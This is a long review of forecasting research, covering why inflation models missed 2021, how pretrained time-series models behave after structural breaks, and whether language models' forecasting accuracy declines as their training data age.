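Stevanović also ran a controlled test in which every model forecast all twelve months of 2021 using only data up to December 2020. The benchmark was an ARMA(1,1), a standard model that predicts inflation from its latest value and the latest forecast error. The errors below are in percentage points.

| Method | Average forecast for 2021 | Error |
|---|---|---|
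| ARMA fitted to 1960–2020 | 3.52% | +3.41 |
| Model that switches between two regimes | 3.29% | +3.64 |
| Model with gradually changing parameters | 1.73% | +5.20 |
| Average of five machine-learning models | 3.00% | +3.93 |
| ARMA plus its average errors from 1973–80 | 5.00% | +1.93 |
| ARMA fitted only to 1973–80 | 6.19% | +0.74 |
| ARMA plus its errors from 1978–79 | 6.83% | +0.10 |
| ARMA weighted towards months with similar oil-price growth | 7.82% | −0.89 |

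The five machine-learning models were three kinds of regression that limit coefficient size, a random forest and a neural network. They used about 128 monthly economic indicators and still did worse than the ARMA, which used only one. Their average forecast fell from 4.65% for January to 2.07% for December, while actual inflation rose from 2.94% to 8.26%. Forecasts for other price indices were similar. For prices excluding food and energy, the average machine-learning forecast was 2.63% and actual inflation was 5.34%. Stevanović reports only the average of the five models, so one of them may have done better.

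The diagnosis is that the training data came mostly from calm decades. Only 96 of the 732 months between 1960 and 2020 fall in 1973 to 1980. An ARMA model fitted to all 732 months has a long-run average of about 3.5%, and its forecasts for 2021 stayed close to that level. The same model fitted only to 1973–80 has a long-run average of about 8.3%. The earlier shifted-average arithmetic applies here, with 3.5% as the old normal level.

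The regime-switching model had the 1970s in its data and could represent high inflation as a separate regime, so too few examples can't be the whole explanation. It failed because it gave the high-inflation regime almost no probability in December 2020, when nothing in recent inflation pointed to it. The model with changing parameters did worst because it had adapted to the temporary fall in prices in early 2020. Adapting quickly after one break can therefore leave a forecaster less prepared for the next.

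Re-estimating the models every month helped only a little. Even with data available in September 2021, the ARMA model's forecasts for the rest of the year never went above about 5%. From May onwards, the machine-learning models raised their forecasts for the next month or so but still predicted a quick return to pre-pandemic rates.

### Could a forecaster have chosen the 1970s in advance?

For the most accurate correction, Stevanović fitted the ARMA to data up to January 1978, recorded its errors over the next twelve months, and added them to the forecasts for 2021. This raised the average forecast from 3.52% to 6.83%, which was almost exactly right. But the average size of the monthly errors fell only from 3.5 percentage points to 2.8. The yearly average was accurate because large errors in both directions cancelled out.

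Stevanović argues that forecasters could have drawn the analogy with the 1970s at the time. By December 2020, an index of supply-chain pressure was four standard deviations above its average, oil prices were recovering quickly, and monetary and fiscal policy were very loose. But the New York Fed first published that index in January 2022, so forecasters in 2020 could have seen only the shipping costs and business surveys behind it. Stevanović, who had lived through Yugoslavia's hyperinflation, used the 1970s as a guide in May 2021 and produced forecasts far above any others available. This is good evidence that drawing the analogy did not require hindsight, but inflation had already begun to rise by then.

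Choosing a particular part of the 1970s is harder to defend. Errors borrowed from 1974 or 1975 would have produced negative inflation forecasts for 2021, because a recession was pulling inflation down in those years. Starting dates between September 1977 and April 1979 give forecasts of 6% to 8%. Stevanović chose 1978 partly because it resembled conditions in early 2021, which a forecaster in December 2020 had not yet seen. Averaging the errors over all 96 starting months gives a fairer figure of 5.00%, which closes a little over two-fifths of the gap.

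The oil-price method was meant to find the right months automatically. It did so for headline consumer prices but failed for two closely related indices. It forecast 3.19% for the Federal Reserve's preferred index, which rose by 5.96%, and 2.21% for prices excluding food and energy, which rose by 5.34%. Its success with headline prices was partly luck, because its forecast had reached 10.18% by December and was heading toward a long-run average of about 14%.

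Stevanović also tested the approach on 1979, using forecast errors from 1973. The corrected inflation forecast was 12.92% and the uncorrected forecast was 8.00%, while actual inflation was 12.45%. This is useful independent evidence, but 1979 was another year in which inflation surged, and Stevanović did not test how often the method would have raised a false alarm. Commodity prices also rose quickly after 2009 while monetary policy was very loose, and a correction based on errors from the 1970s would have made inflation forecasts far too high.

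A sensible forecaster in December 2020 would have given the analogy partial weight. With a 25% chance of a repeat of 1978–79 and a 75% chance of normal conditions, the best forecast was about 4.3%, which was higher than most forecasts at the time but still more than 2.5 points too low.

### Language models with an assigned past

Stevanović then used Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o to test whether forecasters' experience changes their forecasts. The prompt told each model to act as an economist who had worked since the early 1970s, as one who had started in the mid-2000s, or simply as an economist. All three personas received the same data, as available in January, April, July or October 2021. Each model ran every combination of persona and date five times, for a total of 120 forecasts.

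The "experienced" persona always forecast higher inflation than the "young" one, and the neutral persona's forecasts fell in between. The first two forecasts below are averages for the whole of 2021, including months whose inflation was already known.

| Data up to | Experienced | Young | Gap | Months left to forecast | Gap per forecast month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 3.87% | 2.42% | 1.45 | 12 | 1.5 |
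| March 2021 | 5.33% | 3.63% | 1.70 | 9 | 2.3 |
| September 2021 | 6.08% | 5.70% | 0.38 | 3 | 1.5 |

The level of these forecasts is not evidence, because both models were trained on text about the inflation of 2021. Stevanović instead relies on the gap between personas, assuming that this knowledge raises every persona's forecast equally and so cancels out. That assumption is doubtful. The experienced persona's prompt mentions the oil embargo and the stagflation of the 1970s, and later articles about 2021 often discuss these too, so the prompt may elicit more of the model's knowledge of the outcome.

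Stevanović's main reply is that the gap narrows as data accumulate, as it would if the young persona were learning, whereas leaked knowledge should have a constant effect. But the gap narrows mostly because more of the twelve months become the same for both personas, nine of them by October. In the other three months, the gap was as large as in January, so there is no clear sign that the young persona caught up.

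The prompt also told the young persona that its view of inflation was anchored to the low, stable rates of the past two decades. The experiment therefore shows only that a language model will follow a description of how to think about inflation, not that experience improves forecasts.

### Older and younger households

Real people differed in a similar way. In the New York Fed's monthly survey, respondents over 60 expected 4.0% inflation over the next year in February 2021, while those under 40 expected 3.0%. By the middle of the year, the older group expected nearly 6%, almost two percentage points more than the younger group. The gap had vanished by 2024. Stevanović attributes the gap to older people's memories of high inflation in the 1970s, and its disappearance to younger people having since acquired similar memories.

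The older group still underestimated inflation by about three points, as prices rose by 9.1% in the year to June 2022. Before the pandemic, it had also expected about half a point more inflation than the younger group, so part of its success in 2021 came from its tendency to expect higher inflation. Older and younger people also differ in spending and wealth, and the survey comparison does not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of memory.

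Attention may matter as well as memory. In a Hoover Institution working paper comparing consumers with professional forecasters, Goodspeed found a threshold of 3.5% inflation, above which consumers' forecasts were unbiased and their errors did not persist.

### Do professional forecasters repeat the same errors?

A common test compares each forecast error with the forecaster's latest revision. If professionals raise their inflation forecast from 3% to 4% and inflation then averages 5%, they have revised too little. When this happens repeatedly, their errors can be predicted from their revisions. Economists had found this pattern in American inflation forecasts and treated it as a permanent feature of how professionals think.

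*Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, by Morten Tabor, describes his working paper with Roman Frydman, which splits the record from 1970 to 2021 into three periods. In the 1970s, a one-point upward revision went with an error of about +1.1 points, though this estimate just missed statistical significance. From 1980 to 2019, the error was +0.07, indistinguishable from zero. It was positive again in 2020–21, but that period has just eight observations. When Frydman and Tabor estimated the break dates from the data, the link between revisions and errors was significant only from 1972 to early 1974.

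Other researchers agree that the errors change over time but disagree about when. Tabor's *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026) reviews a study by Joshua Stillwagon, which covers 1969 to 2016 and finds that the average forecast reacted too little only after 1999, while individual forecasters revised too far in every period. *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH* (Frydman and Stillwagon, 2021) had earlier found the relationship unstable in the records of 24 individual professionals.

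Professional forecasters' runs of errors, like the ideal baker's, do not prove bad reasoning. Hajdini and Kurmann (2022), in *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*, show that even fully informed, rational forecasters will make predictable errors if the economy switches between regimes. They will appear to react too little in some years and too much in others, and survey forecasts show this pattern. According to Stevanović, a later version of their model explains the errors of the 1970s but not those after 2020.

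Slow attention is another explanation for persistent errors. In the model in *Inflation -- who cares?* (2021), people underestimate inflation for five or six periods after a shock that raises it, then overestimate it. An analyst who looked only at the first few errors would mistake them for a lasting bias.

Professional forecasters' errors can also persist when little is happening. Frydman and Tabor (2022), in *Muth's Hypothesis Under Knightian Uncertainty*, estimate that American inflation fluctuated around 2.5% from the early 1980s to 2007 and around 1.7% afterwards. The professionals' one-quarter-ahead forecasts fluctuated around 2.1% throughout, which implies that they were on average about 0.4 percentage points too low before 2007 and 0.4 points too high after.

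Central banks, which combine models with staff judgment, made the same kind of errors as AI systems in 2021. Tabor's review reports that in 2021 and 2022 Sweden's Riksbank kept predicting that inflation would return to its 2% target while inflation kept climbing, and that nearly every major central bank made large, persistent errors in the same direction. Seong and Lee note that the European Central Bank's forecasts, much like the Bank of Korea's, are too high when inflation is below target and too low when it is above.

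The Riksbank's forecasts for 2025 were again too low, though by less than before, and the errors grew with the horizon. Its staff had adjusted the output of two models, which improved the forecasts on average across all the variables predicted but made the long-horizon inflation forecasts more biased.

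## Do pretrained time-series models recover after a break?

Most of the models in Stevanović's test were fitted to decades of inflation data, which pulled their forecasts towards 3%. A pretrained time-series model, also called a time-series foundation model, is instead trained on many other series, and its parameters stay fixed when it forecasts a new one. The best-known examples include Chronos, TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai.

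*CLOUDADV* (2026), a study of cloud-computing workloads, argues for using pretrained time-series models in changing conditions because they have no parameters fitted to the old workload that could become outdated. But after a break, all their information about the new conditions must come from the input window, the recent history that the user supplies.

### How a frozen model follows a new level

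Chronos-2 subtracts the window's average from every value in the window and divides the result by the window's standard deviation. The network forecasts in these standardised units, and the program then converts the forecast back. If the baker's sales drop from 100 loaves a day to 80, the standardised input looks the same as it did before the drop once the window contains only days after it. The forecasts are then 20 loaves lower and the errors are no larger.

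Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, state this as a rule. If f is the forecast from a window x, then for any positive a and any b,

f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b

because both windows look identical after standardising. They checked the rule on the released models. Doubling every value doubled Chronos-2's forecasts exactly, and adding 1,000 to every value changed its average error by 0.78%, which they put down to rounding. TimesFM, which standardises in a slightly different way, followed the rule even more closely.

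A level shift therefore does no harm once the window contains only data from after the shift, but that can take a long time. Bishi and colleagues used windows of 512 observations, which is 21 days of hourly data, 17 months of daily data or almost 43 years of monthly data. Users can supply a shorter window, but the model then has less data on seasonal patterns, a trade-off similar to the one with re-estimation windows.

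Until then, the window mixes two levels. Suppose it holds w days, k of them since the drop, so that its average is 100 − 20k/w. If the forecast lies a share q of the way from the latest level, 80, to this average, the expected error is

−20q(1 − k/w).

With q = 0.3 and w = 512, the error is about −6 loaves just after the drop, −3 after 256 days and zero after 512 days. The baker's forecasts would be too high for about 17 months. With q = 0, the model would recover almost at once. The error after a break therefore depends on how strongly training has tied the forecasts to the window's average.

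Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, found a pull towards the historical average in simple artificial series. They measured how often forecasts of trends and repeating cycles leaned towards that average, with 0.5 as the ideal score. Chronos-2 scored 0.69, Moirai 0.80 and Toto, a similar model from Datadog, 0.66. The series contained no breaks, so the study did not test recovery, but this pull would probably slow it.

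Results from real shocks are consistent with this. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that forecasts of economic series overshot just after a shock had passed, and their errors then fell gradually to pre-crisis levels. Forecasts made after the pandemic remained systematically biased, and their ranges stayed too wide. Standardising may explain part of the width, since a window that includes the swings of 2020 has a large standard deviation.

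A related series could in principle give early warning of a break. To test whether the models use such information, Ghoroghchian and colleagues supplied a second series that was a copy of the target running ahead of it, and so contained the values to be forecast. On random walks, this barely helped Chronos-2, whose error fell from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of a last-value forecast. They also forecast the flow of the Delaware River with and without data from a gauge about 14 hours upstream. The upstream data reduced Chronos-2's error by 5.9% and that of a small linear model, trained at forecast time, by 24.2%. Chronos-2 was the more accurate of the two without the gauge data, and the linear model only matched it with the data.

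Standardising also doesn't correct for a change in the shape of a series. Bishi and colleagues compared errors under nine shifts in three traffic datasets, such as from weekdays to weekends. In seven of the nine, Chronos-2 and TimesFM did as well or better after the shift. Errors rose most, by up to 29%, for weekend traffic volume in San Diego, even though the raw numbers had changed less than in that dataset's other shifts. The 128-hour window probably explains this. For a forecast made at noon on a Saturday, it began at 4 a.m. on Monday and so included no earlier weekend.

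### A break at different distances from the forecast

Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026), in *SynForecast*, measured the effect of the window directly. They generated artificial monthly series of 144 observations, then made copies that were identical except for one jump of three standard deviations at a chosen date. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions:

- Seasonal Naive repeats the value from the same month a year earlier.
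- AutoETS fits exponential smoothing to the whole history.
- NHITS is a small neural network whose input is the latest 18 months.

The table shows how much the jump added to each method's error. The unit is the average error of a seasonal naive forecast within the known history.

| Position of the jump | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump (total error) | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
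| 72 months before the forecast | 0 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0 | +0.08 | +0.33 |
| 6 months before | +1.14 | +0.15 | +1.39 |
| 1 month before | +1.62 | +1.44 | +1.90 |
| 6 months into the forecast period | +1.14 | +1.28 | +1.33 |

The Seasonal Naive column follows from the number of forecasts that repeat values from before the jump. If the jump came six months before the forecast, half of the twelve values that the method repeats are from the old level, and they supply 12 of the 18 forecasts. If it came one month before, eleven of them are, and they supply 17. The ratio of 17 to 12 is 1.42, the same as the ratio of 1.62 to 1.14.

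NHITS was the most accurate method when there was no jump. Six months after a jump, its total error was 2.11, compared with 0.96 for AutoETS, because AutoETS had the whole history and could still give the latest months more weight. Once the jump was well outside NHITS's 18-month window, it barely affected NHITS's error.

None of the three methods was pretrained in this test, and Sprangers and colleagues work at Nixtla, which develops the software. The result is still relevant to pretrained models because their input windows are long, up to 8,192 observations for Chronos-2, so like AutoETS they usually receive data from both sides of a break. But AutoETS sets its weights for each series, while a pretrained model must have learned from other series when to discount old data.

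### Can a transformer detect a change on its own?

Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai are transformers, the type of network behind language models. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a transformer with fixed parameters can detect a break in its input and adapt. In the paper's problem, an outcome depends linearly on some variables, and the coefficients change once at an unknown date.

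Like the ideal baker, the best forecaster for this problem considers each possible change date, fits the relationship to the data since that date, and makes a forecast. It then averages these forecasts, weighting each by the probability of its date given the data.

Dudley and colleagues prove that a transformer can match this average as closely as desired. Their construction keeps running totals of the data. Subtracting the total at a possible change date from the latest total gives the total since that date, which is all the fit requires. The number of layers stays fixed for a given precision, but the number of attention heads, the parts that look up earlier positions, grows with the number of possible dates. If the input includes the date, a fixed number of heads is enough. The theorem proves that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them.

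Researchers trained small transformers on artificial sequences of 30 points with a change somewhere between points 10 and 20, then tested them with a change at point 12. Right after the change, the errors of models that weren't given its date rose to almost ten times their usual level. A model that received the date one step late recovered immediately. The others needed several more points, but they closely matched the ideal average, so their recovery was about as fast as possible without the date.

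These transformers were trained only on sequences that contained a break, though, so they had learned to expect one. Commercial models train on very different mixtures of series. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that neither Chronos-2 nor TimesFM-2.5 could preserve a regime-switching pattern across its range of controlled tests.

Telling a pretrained model about a change can improve its forecasts. Dudley and colleagues used TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, to forecast infectious diseases in Thailand around policy changes between 1980 and 2021. They added a column giving each observation's distance from the policy change. This reduced the average error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change, and the advantage faded as data from the new regime arrived. But every version, including the baseline, had a column for whether the policy should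 push cases up or down, which a forecaster would have to judge in advance. The 25% is therefore the gain from adding the date of the change to a model that already has its expected direction.

Their second test concerned the US Federal Reserve's scheduled interest-rate announcements. The model predicted the next day's value of the federal funds rate and of the S&P 500 share index, although they describe the task as volatility forecasting. Adding the number of business days to the nearest announcement as an input gave the lowest average error on both series. In both tests the date of the change was known in advance, but the timing of the 2021 rise in inflation was not.

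### Breaks that are only in the data

Following a new level quickly is a mistake if the level has not really changed. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 forecasting models on energy, electricity and weather data with faults inserted into the input. Some faults damaged a few observations, for instance with a mistimed spike. Among the structural faults, one switched the recent data to a new trend, level and seasonal cycle, with gaps around the switch, and another spread a faulty sensor's errors to other series. Each model forecast 96 steps from 336 past values, with and without the fault.

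| Model | Squared error, clean input | Squared error, faulty input | Typical rise under the false regime switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.52 | 163 | 87,000% |
| Chronos | 0.61 | 166 | 69,000% |
| Moirai | 0.68 | 153 | 46,000% |
| Repeating the last value | 1.24 | 130 | 27,400% |
| LSTM, an older neural network | 0.73 | 0.78 | 9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that pretrained models are strong on clean data but the most fragile under structural faults. The evidence for their fragility is clearer than the evidence for their strength. By squared error on clean data, TimesFM ranked second of the 21 models, but Chronos ranked 11th and Moirai 13th. Local faults raised the three models' errors by 8% or less, while structural faults typically raised them by thousands of percent. Across all 21 models, those that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust, with a rank correlation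 of −0.54.

However, *TS-Fault* does not measure recovery, because it changes only the input and leaves the outcomes as they were. The right response is to ignore the altered data, as with the baker's recording error, whereas a model should follow the new data after a real break. A model that always forecast the long-run average would be perfectly robust in *TS-Fault* but would never recover from a real break.

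The pretrained models also did worse than repeating the last value, which suggests that they extended the false trend rather than just accepting the false level. Extending the trend could also worsen forecasts after a real break, if the new trend soon faded. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, set out a more general framework in which the outcomes can change as well as the input. A test of recovery would need both to change.

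### Traffic between two regimes

Some regimes come and go every day. Motorway traffic either flows at about 65 mph or crawls at 10 to 20 mph, and the speeds in between rarely last. *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Chronos and one of Moirai on data from sensors that often record jams in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Each model received 14 hours of speeds and forecast up to an hour ahead.

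In the Bay Area, the average error for forecasts one hour ahead was about 3 mph overall but 11 mph in transitions, meaning periods that were neither entirely free-flowing nor entirely congested. The models' 90% ranges, which should contain the actual speed nine times out of ten, did so in only 55% to 72% of transitions. These ranges tended to centre on 30 to 45 mph, between the two likely outcomes.

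Forecasts drawn from what followed similar speeds in each sensor's history had the same average error in transitions, 11 mph. Their ranges contained the actual speed 82% of the time. Mixing some of these historical speeds into the weakest model's forecasts raised its coverage from 55% to 71%, but the method generally made the ranges 50% to 80% wider.

These figures make the pretrained models look worse than they are. Wang and colleagues sorted the test periods by the speeds that occurred, which a forecaster could not have known. If an ideal forecaster gave a jam a 4% chance, its 90% range could reasonably leave the jam out, and would then cover none of the cases in which a jam formed. Selecting cases by their outcome makes even good forecasts look biased, as with famous economic breaks. The historical forecasts show that better ranges were possible, but the 11 mph errors may be close to unavoidable.

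### The category-error argument and time to recovery

*Position* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that no amount of training will produce a universal time-series model, because the idea rests on a category error. A language model can carry what it learns from one text to another because a word like "apple" means much the same in a recipe and in a poem. A spike in a share price and a spike in a heart trace share only their format. On this view, a model trained on both can learn only what all series have in common, and may end up as a compute-heavy way to smooth data.

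They add that a short history can fit incompatible processes. The values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 might be a share price with an upward drift, which could keep rising, or a machine approaching a set point of 10, which will slow down. The machine in their equation would rise in shrinking steps, giving 1, 2, 2.9, 3.7, 4.4, but with noisy data the two processes could look alike. When the source is unknown, the best forecast is a compromise between the two forecasts.

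Their last argument concerns outside interventions, such as a new policy. A model that receives only past values cannot foresee these, so its error has a minimum that more training cannot remove. They therefore want researchers to stop ranking models mainly by accuracy on fixed benchmarks and to measure time to recovery (TTR) instead:

TTR = the smallest k ≥ 1 for which E(t + k) ≤ E(baseline)

Here t is the date of the break, E(t + k) is the size of the error k periods later, and E(baseline) is the average error size in a stable period before the break. In this invented example, both models had a baseline error of 2.

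| Periods since the break | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model A's error | 20 | 16 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Size of model B's error | 20 | 13 | 11 | 1 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 13 | 11 |

Model A has a TTR of 6 and model B a TTR of 3, although only model A recovers. A single accurate forecast, even one due to chance, satisfies the formula. If a model's errors are independent and normally distributed, and the break leaves it with a permanent bias of two standard deviations, about 11% of its errors will still be no larger than the old average. It would then meet the formula's criterion for recovery after about nine periods on average without improving.

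Requiring the average of three consecutive errors to return to the baseline would fix the problem in the example. Model A meets that condition in periods 6 to 8, when its errors average 1.7, and model B never does. The formula also gives no value for a model that never recovers. In that case, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the recovery time to the full length of the test and labels the system unrecovered.

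A better formula would still leave other problems. A model with a poor baseline has an easy target, so TTR needs to appear alongside accuracy. If the world has become noisier, even a perfect model may never return to its old error, so a comparison with a forecaster fitted only to the new data would be fairer. For forecasts several periods ahead, the count should start with the first forecast issued after the break, because earlier ones could not have accounted for the break.

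### How well does the argument hold up?

The minimum error from unforeseen interventions applies to every method that uses only past values, including exponential smoothing, so it gives no reason to prefer one of those methods over a pretrained model. It also limits how well a model can predict a break, not how well it can recover once data from the new regime arrive. Dudley and colleagues' transformers show that a frozen network can adapt to such data about as fast as the evidence allows, at least on problems like those it trained on.

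Broad training has also produced accurate forecasts. The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares three pretrained models with statistical and neural methods on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks. All three had lower overall errors than any of those methods. Dai and colleagues reply that some benchmark data may have been in the models' training sets, and that average scores reward smooth forecasts. Both objections weaken benchmark scores as evidence that the models recover well after a break, but they don't show that the models recover badly.

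*When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) reports more mixed results. On 16 of 30 datasets, the best pretrained model beat the best classical method however much data the classical method had. On six others, classical methods needed at most 5% of the data to get ahead. These six included American economic indicators and exchange rates, which fits the category-error argument, but also solar, wind, weather and river data. On the remaining eight, classical methods needed between 20% and all of the data.

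Dai and colleagues accept that pretrained models are useful for new series with little history, and they support large models trained on closely related series, such as traffic and electricity demand. A series that has just gone through a break also has little relevant history, so one option is to drop the data from before the break and give the pretrained model the rest as if it were a new series. Sprangers and colleagues' results suggest that this could help but may not be the best choice. With only a few dozen observations of daily, monthly or quarterly data, their small pretrained network had errors 26% to 34% lower than the same network trained from scratch, but AutoETS was more accurate than either.

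## Do language models forecast worse as their training data age?

Unlike a pretrained time-series model, a language model without retrieval receives no recent data, so its errors should grow as the world moves on.

It is hard to measure whether forecasts get worse as training data age, because a model's accuracy can drop after its training cutoff for two reasons. Its training text often contains the answers to questions about earlier events, and it loses this unfair advantage on later ones. Its background knowledge, such as who holds an office or what a product costs, also goes out of date, and only this second effect would mean that the model forecasts worse with age.

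### Five years of questions from the news

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) introduced Daily Oracle, a growing set of questions. Each day, OpenAI models turn news articles into questions that someone could have asked before the article appeared. The study used 16,783 true/false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions, with answers dated from January 2020 to December 2024. Eight models, none newer than 2024, answered them without outside information.

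Average accuracy on true/false questions fell from 64.7% at the start to 50.7% at the end, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On multiple-choice questions, it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. The table gives true/false accuracy for four of the models.

| Model | Training cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 81% | 80% | 78% | 74% | 64% |
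| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70% | 66% | 60% | 61% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 63% | 60% | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Unknown | 58% | 53% | 43% | 39% | 36% |

Mixtral scored far below chance because it often declined to answer, and the study counted refusals as errors. Mistral-7B, from the same company, had the same problem. The yearly average accuracy fell from 64.4% in 2020 to 52.5% in 2024, or from 66.7% to 57.2% without these two models. Refusals therefore explain why the average came so close to chance but don't explain the decline, which Dai and colleagues also found when they left refusals out.

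A bigger problem is that a model may remember the answers from its training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ran to April 2024, so its 81% accuracy on questions about 2020 does not measure forecasting. Its accuracy fell to 74% on questions about 2023, which was also before the cutoff. This suggests that its training data covered recent events more thinly than older ones.

Other studies have found similar gradual declines. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), accuracy on medical guidelines fell roughly linearly as the guidelines became more recent, without a sharp drop at the cutoff. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested models on successive versions of software libraries. Scores fell on newer releases for functions that had changed but not for stable ones, which the study attributes to how little code using the new versions existed at training time.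 *FinCutBench* (2026) tested knowledge of financial facts month by month, and the decline was abrupt for one model and gradual for another. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 37.0% to 27.2% between January and February 2025, while Haiku 5.5 began to decline in October 2025 and reached its estimated boundary only in June 2026.

Daily Oracle gives mixed evidence that models' accuracy falls faster after their training cutoffs. Five of its eight models have known cutoffs, which gives ten comparisons across the two question types, multiple-choice and true/false. Accuracy fell faster after the cutoff in six comparisons and more slowly in four. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by 4% a year before its cutoff and 19% a year after it, but its true/false accuracy fell by 6% a year before and 2% a year after.

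GPT-3.5 provides the cleanest test because three full years of questions came after its training cutoff. Its true/false accuracy in those years was 59.4%, 57.1% and 56.1%. With about 3,400 questions a year, that 3.3-point fall is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Its multiple-choice accuracy was 44.4%, 41.5% and 43.1%, and those changes could easily be noise. If the questions stayed equally hard, the model's accuracy seems to decline slowly, by perhaps one or two points a year.

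It isn't clear that the models got worse at forecasting as their training data aged, since no people answered the same questions for comparison. When Dai and colleagues gave the models the article containing the answer, accuracy rose to around 90% but still declined over the years for most models. They attribute this decline to outdated internal representations, but harder or more poorly written questions in later years would produce the same pattern. All eight models also began to lose accuracy faster around September 2021, regardless of their training cutoffs. This suggests a shared cause, either the questions or, as Dai and colleagues suspect, training data that contain more text from before that date.

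Whether a decline appears can also depend on how the questions are written. *Test of Time* (2025) evaluated eight models over 26 months and found no decline after the cutoff on questions that a language model had written from scientific papers. A decline did appear when the researchers turned the same papers into fill-in-the-blank questions.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) points out another weakness of questions written from finished news stories. They cover only events that somebody chose after the outcome was known, and their wording can give the answer away. Some need no forecast. For example, one Daily Oracle question asks how many American states the April 2024 eclipse would cross, which astronomers had worked out long before.

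Dai and colleagues also ran their test on questions that people had submitted to forecasting platforms. Accuracy fluctuated from month to month without a clear trend. They attribute this to poor questions and sparse early data, but the study that found no decline as training data aged used the same kind of question.

### Market questions before and after 2025

Li, Li and Cong (*Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders bet on events. Each model saw only the question. They used the test set, called RMF, to compare questions resolved by the end of 2024 with questions resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards. The table shows the Brier scores.

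| Model | Listed training cutoff | Resolved by end of 2024 | Resolved from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.220 | 0.189 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | October 2023 | 0.264 | 0.234 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | October 2023 | 0.231 | 0.210 |

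Each Claude model's two scores are within about 0.03 of each other. Every model did slightly better on the later questions, but those were easier. Always forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored 0.233 on the earlier group and 0.215 on the later one. Claude Opus beat that baseline by 0.026 on the earlier questions and 0.022 on the later ones, so its advantage hardly changed.

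This result combines two changes that roughly cancelled out. Opus became worse at separating events that happened from events that did not, so its resolution, the part of the score that measures this ability, fell from 0.048 to 0.034. But its stated probabilities came closer to the actual frequencies, so its calibration error fell from 0.023 to 0.012. If ageing had given the model a growing bias, its calibration error should have risen.

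Li, Li and Cong divide the two groups at the earliest Claude cutoff. Three of the four Claude models have listed cutoffs after 30 June 2025, so their training data may contain some of the later outcomes. A clean test of all four would divide the groups at the latest cutoff.

Remembered outcomes probably made little difference to the scores. About 42% of the later questions that both Sonnet models answered resolved between the training cutoffs of Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. If Sonnet 4.6 had remembered those outcomes, it should have scored much better than Sonnet 4.5, but it scored 0.004 worse, a difference well within the range of chance.

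The models scored no better on questions from before 2025, so they seem to have remembered few of those outcomes either. Many Polymarket questions may be too obscure to appear in training data. If a model never learned the answers, we wouldn't expect its scores to drop suddenly at its training cutoff, so the absence of such a drop in RMF is weak evidence about ageing.

Li, Li and Cong acknowledge that they did not break the scores down by time since the cutoff. Their closest check widened the gap between the two groups of questions from 0 to 360 days. The later group's score stayed between 0.180 and 0.195, which is some evidence against rapid ageing within a year. But widening the gap also changes which questions remain. Without market prices or human forecasts for comparison, a shift to easier questions could hide a modest loss of accuracy.

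The models' errors also became more alike. The average correlation between two models' squared errors on the same question rose from 0.42 in the earlier group to 0.62 in the later one, and from 0.53 to 0.75 among the Claude models. Li, Li and Cong think models hedge in the same way on events none of them has seen, which makes agreement between models weaker evidence that a forecast is right.

### When the model already knows the answer

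Memory makes a large difference on better-known questions. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models about 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' Brier scores averaged 0.11 on questions that resolved before every model's cutoff and 0.24 on questions that resolved after every cutoff. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the same two groups, so the questions had not become much harder.

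Scores worsened suddenly at each model's training cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 in September 2024 and about 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in January 2025. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, between the two cutoffs, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). These jumps occurred only because the training data no longer contained the answers, though on a graph they would look like dramatic ageing.

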